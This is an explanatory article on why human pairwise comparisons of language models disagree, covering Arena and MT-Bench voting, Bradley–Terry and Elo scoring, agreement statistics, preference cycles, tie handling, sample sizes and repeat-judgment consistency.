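# Why human pairwise comparisons of language models disagree, and how evaluation protocols can be tested

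## How people's choices between two answers become a ranking of models

Pairwise comparison is a way of evaluating language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. Researchers collect thousands or millions of these verdicts, use them to compute a score for each model, and rank the models by score. The method suits requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a travel article, because a program cannot simply mark the answers right or wrong. It also avoids grades, which are hard to compare because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over absolute scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one grading standard.

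Developers test unreleased models under code names on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, wrote that the votes had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. The votes are also useful for training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Researchers also use human votes to check LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that compare answers in place of people. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), for example, measured several such judges against Arena votes as the ground truth, so any fault in the votes carries over into that check.

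### A study with recruited evaluators

MT-Bench is a small, controlled example. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

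Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-V1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Each item is a prompt with two models' answers to it. Six models form 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each give 2,400 possible items.

The evaluators were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. They received $20 for judging 20 questions. They saw each question with two answers labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", without the models' names, so that a model's reputation could not sway the choice. They were told to choose the assistant that followed the user's request and answered it better, weighing factors such as accuracy, depth and creativity. They were also told to ignore the order and length of the answers and to use the tie button sparingly. Evaluators had a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions, and could skip up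 to five questions if they felt unsure. Each person voted on the first turn and then on the second.

This produced about 3,000 votes, slightly more than one per possible item. The agreement figures therefore cover only the items that at least two evaluators judged.

The study's protocol consists of the prompts, the evaluators, the wording of the question, the answer options, the assignment of items to people and the method of counting. Each of these is a choice that could have been made differently.

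### An open voting site

Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets its visitors decide much of the protocol. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023, and *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023) reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models that the site selects. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. In the standard format, the visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations in which a model or company name appeared, since an answer can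 reveal which model wrote it.

Arena's evaluator pool is whoever visits the site. Chiang and colleagues expected these visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Visitors write their own prompts, and in January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. These prompts cover a wider range than 80 handwritten questions can. But nearly every item appears only once, and only one visitor judges it, so Arena's ordinary votes cannot show whether a second person would have agreed or whether the same visitor would choose the same answer a week later.

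Arena also changes its protocol while the ranking is running. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. The site discards any of these votes without a winner, and the prompts behind them are longer and harder.

### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of the votes is each model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The win rate depends on how ties are counted, so two reports can correctly give different win rates for the same votes. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 50% if a tie counts as zero wins, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the researchers exclude ties.

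Singh and colleagues point out a more serious weakness, that a plain win rate ignores the strength of the opponents. A model that beats weak rivals 60% of the time may be worse than one that beats strong rivals only half the time. This matters a great deal on a site with 427 models, which form 90,951 possible pairs. Each pair would get about 100 votes if the votes were spread evenly, but they aren't, because the site retires old models, adds new ones, and gives some models far more comparisons than others.

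Arena deals with this through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each AI model one score, s, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the two scores are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. As A's lead grows, the chance climbs toward 100% without reaching it. A computer finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. The classic version doesn't account for ties. Arena counted a clear win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

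Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so one could add the same number to every score and change nothing. Arena's published points use that freedom. Huang and colleagues report a scale factor of 400, a starting value of 1,000 and a shift that puts one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, at exactly 1,114. The factor of 400 comes from chess ratings, where the convention is to work in powers of ten rather than powers of e:

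chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is A's points minus B's. A model that leads by 10 points has a 51.4% chance of winning, counting a tie as half a win. The chance rises to 57% at 50 points, 64% at 100 and 91% at 400. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same scale. A score of 1,500, for example, does not measure the share of questions a model answered well.

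Converting score differences into win rates makes a leaderboard easier to interpret. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. Its 7-point lead over the second-place model corresponds to 51 wins in 100. It would beat the tenth-place model, which had 1,501 points, about 54 times in 100. Despite the gap in rank, a visitor who compared the first and tenth models a few times would have trouble telling which was better.

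The Bradley–Terry model can also rank language models that were never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 64 of 100. Bradley–Terry puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, which implies that A would beat C 76% of the time. This inference allows votes on different pairs to be combined into one ranking, but it is an assumption. People might prefer C to A, and no single set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

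The scores are estimated from a finite number of votes, so each one is uncertain. Chiang and colleagues therefore put a confidence interval around every score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. This rank can differ from the model's position by score. In a sample table from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published leaderboard code, OpenAI's o3 is fourth by score, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, from 1,118 to 1,131, lies wholly above it, so o3 would rank second under this rule, tied with four other models.

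### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the most direct measure of whether people agree. Zheng and colleagues defined it as the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B on a question, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that question is one third.

On the first turn of MT-Bench, evaluators agreed with one another 63% of the time when ties counted as verdicts, and 81% when the researchers left out every vote for a tie. Much of that difference arises because people vote for a tie when two answers are close, so removing ties removes many of the hard cases. Agreement by chance is also higher without ties, since evaluators who chose at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 33% with three.

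Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement between two evaluators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators agree on 80 of 100 items and each prefers model A on half of them. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Now suppose both prefer A on 90 of the 100 items and again agree on 80. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa falls to −0.11, and the 80% agreement is no evidence of shared judgment about individual items. But kappa can also be low because one model was plainly better on almost every item, which left the evaluators little to disagree about, so interpreting it requires the win rates as well.

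An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, as in the earlier example, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators on 85% of verdicts without ties, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 understood people better than they understood each other. When Zheng and colleagues compared everyone with the majority verdict instead, individual humans scored 90% and GPT-4 85%, though the human score is somewhat inflated because each person's own vote is part of the majority.

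Kendall's tau measures agreement between two whole rankings rather than between individual verdicts. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models, for example, form six pairs. If one study ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, only B and C switch order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

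Tau weights all pairs equally. The ranking B, A, C, D also has a tau of 0.67 with the first study's ranking, although it puts a different model first. With 427 models, swapping the top two leaves tau above 0.9999. A high tau alone therefore doesn't show that two rankings agree on which model is best.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

"Human evaluations disagree" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

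| What is inconsistent | What one compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| One person over time | The same evaluator's verdicts on the same item, on two occasions | Repeat agreement: the share of verdicts that stay the same |
| Different people on one item | Verdicts from several evaluators under one protocol | Percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa |
| Different protocols | Verdicts or win rates before and after a change in, say, the question or the evaluator pool | Change in verdicts or win rates |
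| Different final rankings | Two ordered lists of models | Kendall's tau, or whether first place changes |

When an evaluator's choice differed from GPT-4's, MT-Bench showed the evaluator GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Evaluators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. People's choices can therefore change on a second look, but this doesn't show how consistent one person is over time, because the evaluators had just read an argument for the other side. Nobody measured how many would have changed their minds without it.

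*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. Among 24,508 visitors who could be followed for at least a month through an identifier derived from their network address, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. The visitors' standards appear to have risen. These votes do not measure repeat agreement, because the visitors wrote new prompts each time instead of judging the same items again.

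To measure how often different people agree on the same comparison, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 Arena comparisons as experts. One set compared GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, and the other compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The Arena visitors who first judged them agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of verdicts, depending on the expert and the opposing model. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of verdicts in one set and 79% in the other.

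Chiang and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreements with one another mostly to prompts without a single right answer, and the additional disagreement between visitors and experts mostly to visitors overlooking factual errors. The second explanation is plausible, but the experts also had instructions to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Visitors given the same instructions might have caught the same errors, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the protocol.

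### When disagreement leaves the order alone

The visitors and both experts all put GPT-4-Turbo ahead overall, although visitors and experts differed on as many as 27% of the individual verdicts. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of comparisons according to the visitors and 89% and 87% according to the two experts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76%, 83% and 89%, respectively.

Two evaluators can agree on individual items no more often than chance and still rank the models the same way. Suppose both judge the same 100 items and each prefers model A on 60 of them, but their choices are otherwise independent. They will both pick A on about 36 items and both pick B on about 16, which gives 52% agreement and a kappa of zero. Each evaluator still ranks A first with a win rate of 60%. A ranking depends on the total wins, so disagreements in one direction cancel those in the other, however many there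 are.

Similarly, Arena's visitors became harder to satisfy but kept the same view of which model was better. Chen and colleagues found that in 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

Ties and random votes can shrink the rating gaps between models without changing their order. A model that wins 64% of the votes that name a winner leads its opponent by 100 points. If "both are bad" makes up 20% of all votes and the researchers count it as a tie, the win rate drops to 61.2% and the lead to 79 points. Evaluators who press a button at random in 20% of cases have the same effect. Such noise pulls every win rate toward 50% and makes close models harder to separate, but with enough votes it does not reverse their order. More votes do not correct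 a preference that most evaluators share. If most of them favour longer answers, collecting more votes only makes the advantage of the model that writes more look more certain.

Small disagreements between judges can change a ranking when models are close. In the expert check, the visitors and the first expert had GPT-4-Turbo beating Llama-2-13B more often than it beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, which suggests that Llama-2-13B is the weaker of the two opponents. The second expert's verdicts suggest the opposite, with GPT-4-Turbo beating Llama-2-13B 87% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 89% of the time. There were too few comparisons to settle a difference that small, and the two opponents were never compared directly. Still, judges who agreed on first place would have disagreed about second. In an even closer contest, two evaluators could agree on 98 of 100 items, with a kappa of 0.96, and still name different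 winners, because one gave model A 51 wins and the other gave it 49.

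## When pairwise votes can and cannot give one ranking

Pairwise votes give a single ranking of models only under certain conditions. Each model must have one strength that holds against every opponent. Evaluators must be interchangeable, so that a different sample of people would vote in the same proportions. The prompts must represent the way people will use the models. The verdict on a model must not depend on which rival appears beside it. Singh and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry model assumes an unbiased choice of which models to compare, and transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Real votes break all of these conditions to some extent, sometimes enough to change the ranking.

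### One strength for each model

The Bradley–Terry formula requires more than transitivity because its odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 4 to 1, or 80%, for A over C. Xing (2026) states the exact condition in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. One score per model can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A.

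When win rates break this condition, the ranking can look wrong even though the majorities are consistent. In one version of Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry orders the models by their average win rates, which are 60% for A and 64% for B (40% against A and 88% against C). It therefore puts B first and A second, even though A beats both B and C head to head.

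Xing treats A as the better model and attributes the votes to limited attention, which is one possible explanation. In this account, evaluators easily see B's advantage over C but tend to miss the quality that gives A a larger advantage over C. Someone who wants the model that does best against a typical rival could reasonably choose B, and the votes alone are not enough to determine which choice is right.

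A ranking based on a single opponent depends heavily on which opponent is chosen. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. They used each model as the baseline in turn. 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models on average. Because the judge was an LLM, these results show that the method is fragile but not how much human rankings would change.

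### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three equal groups of evaluators judge models A, B and C. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each evaluator's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of evaluators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the pairwise votes give no best model. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it in elections.

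The ranking now depends on which pairs the researchers compare. If they collect votes only on A against B and B against C, Bradley–Terry ranks A first, 120 points above B and 240 above C. It predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, but A would win only 33%. If they compare only B with C and C with A, the same people's votes rank B first. If they collect equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, the models tie.

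This can happen even when no pair is left out. If 45% of the votes compare A with B, 45% compare B with C and 10% compare C with A, A still comes first, about 64 points above B. More votes in the same proportions only narrow the confidence intervals around that result. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point that when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, different ways of choosing pairs can give different rankings, even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences. Voting sites have good reasons to choose pairs unevenly. They want to separate closely ranked models, assess new ones quickly and show visitors good answers.

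The remedy is to weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair. In the example, a vote on C against A would count 4.5 times as much as a vote on either of the other pairs, and the three models would tie again. This makes the result independent of the sampling if every pair has some chance of appearing. But one score per model still does not fit the preferences, because the models tie even though A loses to C by two to one.

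### How often cycles occur

If three evaluators each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies similar reasoning to longer lists by dividing the answers into separate groups of three, each with its own chance of a cycle. With three random evaluators and 30 answers, ten such groups give at least a 43.5% chance of a cycle. Real evaluators agree that some answers are better than others, which makes cycles rarer, so we need data to know how common they are.

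There is little human data on how often pairwise votes form cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven datasets of votes on text, search, image and video systems. Four contain at least one cycle: an early set of Arena text votes, and sets on vision, image generation and video generation. Votes on five newer text models contain none. In every dataset one model beats all the others, so the cycles do not affect first place. The margins within the cycles are also very small. Among the image generators, B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% and C beats B 51%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates, and a few more votes might remove the cycle.

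*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies voting rules from elections to 33,000 Arena conversations between 20 models. The resulting rankings mostly match Arena's, apart from a cycle among three low-ranked models (GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and ChatGLM). *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* also gives an example of an Arena text cycle among these three models, but its example comes from the same public set of votes, so it is not an independent finding.

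Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted 393 three-model cycles in a larger set of Arena votes on 57 models, and 19 in SLAM, a controlled human evaluation of 11 models. Eleven models form 165 groups of three, so about one group in nine is a cycle, compared with one in four if coin tosses had decided every pair. But many of the 19 cycles could be due to chance, because SLAM has only about 52 votes per pair, and a model with a true win rate of 55% would lose the majority vote about one time in five.

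Xing's analysis of Arena votes is the most careful test because it estimates how much circularity noise alone would produce. Xing started with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Circularity, the part of the win rates that no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of their total variation, measured in squared log odds. In 2,000 simulations in which Bradley–Terry was exactly true, that share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of them. So a single score per model does not quite fit these votes. But the misfit is small, no individual cycle can be distinguished from noise, and the evidence weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win. Xing also notes that the votes combine many people and prompts. The circularity could come from mixing groups with different preferences, as in the example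 above, even if every voter is consistent.

Arena's one-off votes can't show whether one person's preferences form a cycle on a single prompt. Xu and colleagues tested LLM judges for such cycles instead. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did on 21% to 23%. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders of the answers, no cycles remained among the 20 models.

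### The mix of prompts

Changing the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B on 60% of coding prompts and 44% of writing prompts. With an even mix, A wins 52% of the time and leads by 14 Elo points. If only 20% of the prompts concern coding, A wins 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 44% = 47.2% of the time and trails by about 19 points. A leads only when coding makes up more than 37.5% of the prompts. Both rankings are correct for their own mix, but a novelist choosing a model needs the result for writing prompts alone. Similarly, if two groups of evaluators disagree about A and B, the winner depends on each group's share of the pool.

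Overall win rates can rank two models in the wrong order when the models receive different prompts. Suppose A beats a common rival on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of writing prompts, while B beats it on 55% and 40%. A is better at both tasks. But if A's prompts are 80% writing and B's are 80% coding, A wins 48% overall and B wins 52%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Assigning models to prompts at random prevents it, but it can still occur when comparing models that entered a site at different times, if visitors' prompts changed in between.

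Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such differences in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate rankings for language families. In these rankings, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions, and Grok-4 fell to last place in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They conclude that the overall ranking hides groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

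Some of this movement is surely noise. Moondra and colleagues compared rankings for groups with as few as 50 votes, which is less than one vote per model, and they measured how well each ranking fits on the same votes that produced it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores will fit a small set of votes closely whether or not the speakers of a language have similar preferences. The paper also reports that about 72% of the votes that pick a winner are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair. An ordinary 64–36 split would produce that figure without deep conflict, since the loser's 36 votes cancel 36 of the winner's. The results do show that the overall ranking is a poor guide for some languages, but not whether the people or their prompts are responsible, since speakers of different languages also ask different questions.

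The mix of topics mattered less in a narrower setting, *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on 120 tasks that involve building interactive data dashboards, with an LLM judge choosing the winner. Removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places, and Kendall's tau with the full ranking stayed at or above 0.857. The number of tasks had a larger effect. Average tau was 0.81 for random sets of 25 tasks and 0.87 for sets of 50.

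### How many votes a small lead requires

Even when every condition holds, a close contest takes many votes to settle. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of announcing one when the models are equal. For independent votes without ties on one pair of models, the number required is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

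Here d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the models are close.

| True win rate | Lead in points | Votes required |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 784 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. These numbers are minimums, because votes that share a person or a prompt are not fully independent, so they carry less information.

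Many published studies have only a few hundred judgments. With 300 votes, a study has 80% power only if the better model's true win rate is about 58% or higher. If the true win rate is 52%, more than one in five such studies would put the weaker model ahead. MT-Bench has only about 200 votes per pair of models, which is enough to detect a 60% win rate but not one much lower. A study that finds no significant difference between two good models may have been too small to detect one.

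If one score per model fits the votes, Bradley–Terry can use indirect comparisons to reduce the number of direct votes needed, but the ranking is still uncertain. According to Sargent and colleagues, the votes for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29.

### The choice of ranking algorithm

Researchers can turn the same votes into different orders by changing the calculation. Daynauth and colleagues compared four methods. Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once. Elo, from chess, goes through them one at a time and adjusts both scores after each:

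new score = old score + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k is a constant the researcher picks. If two models have equal scores and k is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Glicko works like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each score is, so the score of a model with few comparisons changes faster. The fourth method, a Markov chain, uses a random walk between models that usually moves to the winner of a randomly chosen comparison. It ranks the models by how much time the walk spends at each.

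The ranking methods largely agreed on SLAM, where every model had between 501 and 529 comparisons. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every pair of methods. On Arena, where models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons each, the correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. Bradley–Terry and Glicko correlated at 0.99 on SLAM but 0.81 on Arena.

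No method was best at everything. Daynauth and colleagues took groups of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. On Arena, Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of cases, Elo in 68%, Glicko in 57% and the Markov chain in 51%. But when they used three quarters of the votes to predict the number of wins in the rest, Elo scored 0.90 out of 1, Glicko 0.88, Bradley–Terry 0.82 and the Markov chain 0.77. They still advise against Elo, because its results depend on k and on the order of the votes. Researchers reduce the effect of order by shuffling the votes and repeating the calculation many times, but two runs of 10,000 shuffles each still put the same two SLAM models in opposite orders. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large and uneven sets of votes, and Bradley–Terry for small controlled studies.

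Ranking methods disagree mostly because some pairs of models are compared more often than others. In DashArena, Bradley–Terry, plain average win rates and Thurstone–Mosteller, which replaces Bradley–Terry's logistic curve with a bell curve, all ranked eight models in the same order. The design nearly guarantees this agreement, because every model met every other about equally often. The ranking used 3,325 of the 3,360 possible verdicts from 28 pairs of models on 120 tasks. A study that can assign its own comparisons can avoid most of the disagreement by balancing them.

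### What a tie means

Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the models are equally good. But people may also choose a tie because the prompt was so easy that any model would have answered it well. Such a tie contains little information about the models, yet counting it still pulls their scores together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found support for the second reading in three sets of Arena votes, of which 30% to 40% were ties. They went through the votes in order and predicted each one, including ties, from the scores so far. Ignoring ties when updating the scores improved predictions slightly, by about 1% to 3% on average, depending on the rating method. For Bradley–Terry on search tasks, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

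They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores hardly mattered, and ties were slightly rarer only in the widest tenth of gaps. If a tie mainly meant equal quality, ties should become much less common as the gap grows. However, Arena tends to match models of similar strength, so there are few very unequal pairs to test this on.

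How ties are scored can change the order when some models tie more often than others. Suppose that against the same rival, A wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, while B wins 61 and loses 39. B leads 61% to 60% if ties count as half a win, but A leads 62.5% to 61% if ties are dropped. The effect across a whole leaderboard is usually slight. Chen and colleagues calculated scores from 1.8 million Arena votes with ties as half wins, and again from only the votes that named a winner. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.999, though models with close scores could still change places.

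A "both are bad" vote is more likely to indicate a hard prompt than an easy one. Chen and colleagues counted these votes as ties, while Moondra and colleagues left them out. Neither method distinguishes two equally poor answers from two that failed in different ways.

A win rate near 50% is also ambiguous, because, as Xing points out, it can mean that two answers are almost equally good or that one is much better in a way evaluators rarely notice. More votes of the same kind can't separate these cases, but response times might. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained some.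 Comparing two essays is a very different task, and a slow vote may only mean that the answers were long. Still, annotation platforms typically record decision times, so researchers could test the idea on comparisons of language models.

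## Asking again: repeated judgments by one person and by several

A 60–40 split between two answers could mean that 40% of evaluators really prefer the less popular answer, or that everyone is unsure and choosing partly at random. Researchers can begin to separate these cases by asking the same person to judge the same item again and measuring how often the two judgments agree, though the published measurements are small.

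### The same person, the same two answers

The most direct measurement of how consistently one person judges the same pair comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it has stored about them. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to notes about the participant for only one. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

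Participants who had first said "much better" chose the same side again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), against 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The overall rate of 68% has a 95% interval of about 57% to 78%, which would be wider after accounting for the fact that all the comparisons came from only ten people.

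Some of the changes were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. But an LLM had selected pairs with substantial differences, so repeat agreement might be lower on ordinary pairs. Because consistency was low, the researchers kept only the "much better" choices for their model, 291 of the 673 that named a preferred answer. This gives cleaner data but discards the close comparisons, which matter most when two models are nearly equal.

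*AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, includes a case with a longer gap between judgments. Weeks after judging answers in their own conversation, one participant tried to reproduce those choices and matched 60% of them. The same person did about as well with other participants' choices, matching 64% across six other conversations. This is only an anecdote, because the repeated judgments come from one person and one conversation.

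People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), but they were rating similarity rather than quality. Eight people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again in the same session, in reversed order and with at least 12 other items in between. They repeated their first rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed a rating by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, or people may have remembered their first ratings.

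### What random errors do to a win rate

Suppose every evaluator has a fixed preference on each item but gives the opposite verdict 20% of the time, at random. Two verdicts match if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Now suppose evaluators truly prefer model A on 60% of items. A keeps 80% of those wins and picks up 20% of the wins that should have gone to B:

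observed win rate = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

More generally, if e is the error rate,

observed win rate − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 50%)

With e at 20%, the win rate's distance from 50% shrinks to 0.6 of its true size. On Arena's scale, a 70-point lead becomes 42 points, and the number of votes needed to detect it with 80% power rises from 196 to about 544. But this noise doesn't reverse the models' order, because the multiplier is the same for every pair and stays positive as long as evaluators are right more often than wrong.

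A program can predict people's choices more often than people repeat them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the trained model predicted 72.8% of "much better" choices, while participants repeated 74% of such choices. Under the simple error model, 74% repeat agreement implies an error rate of about 15%, so a program that always predicted the true preference would match about 85% of verdicts. By this estimate, the trained model still had room to improve. Repeat agreement is lower than 85% because an error on either occasion can make two judgments differ, while a prediction has to match only one noisy verdict.

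The 68% figure could arise if people err 20% of the time, or if they have firm views on 36% of items and choose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Judging each item a third time would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict three identical verdicts 52% of the time. With a fourth judgment the predictions differ slightly, with four identical verdicts expected 41% of the time under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

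High repeat agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are good, either. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will repeat every verdict perfectly.

### Whether there was a preference to report

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on some issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this work to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. They sort those judgments into four categories and illustrate the categories with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale.

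| Category | What lies behind the score | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
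| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though here an unsettled one | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts are based on little data. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of scores in which the same person had rated near-duplicate items. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 44 of these pairs involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often people lack a real preference. The three scores for "Hello" may account for up to three of the 44 pairs.

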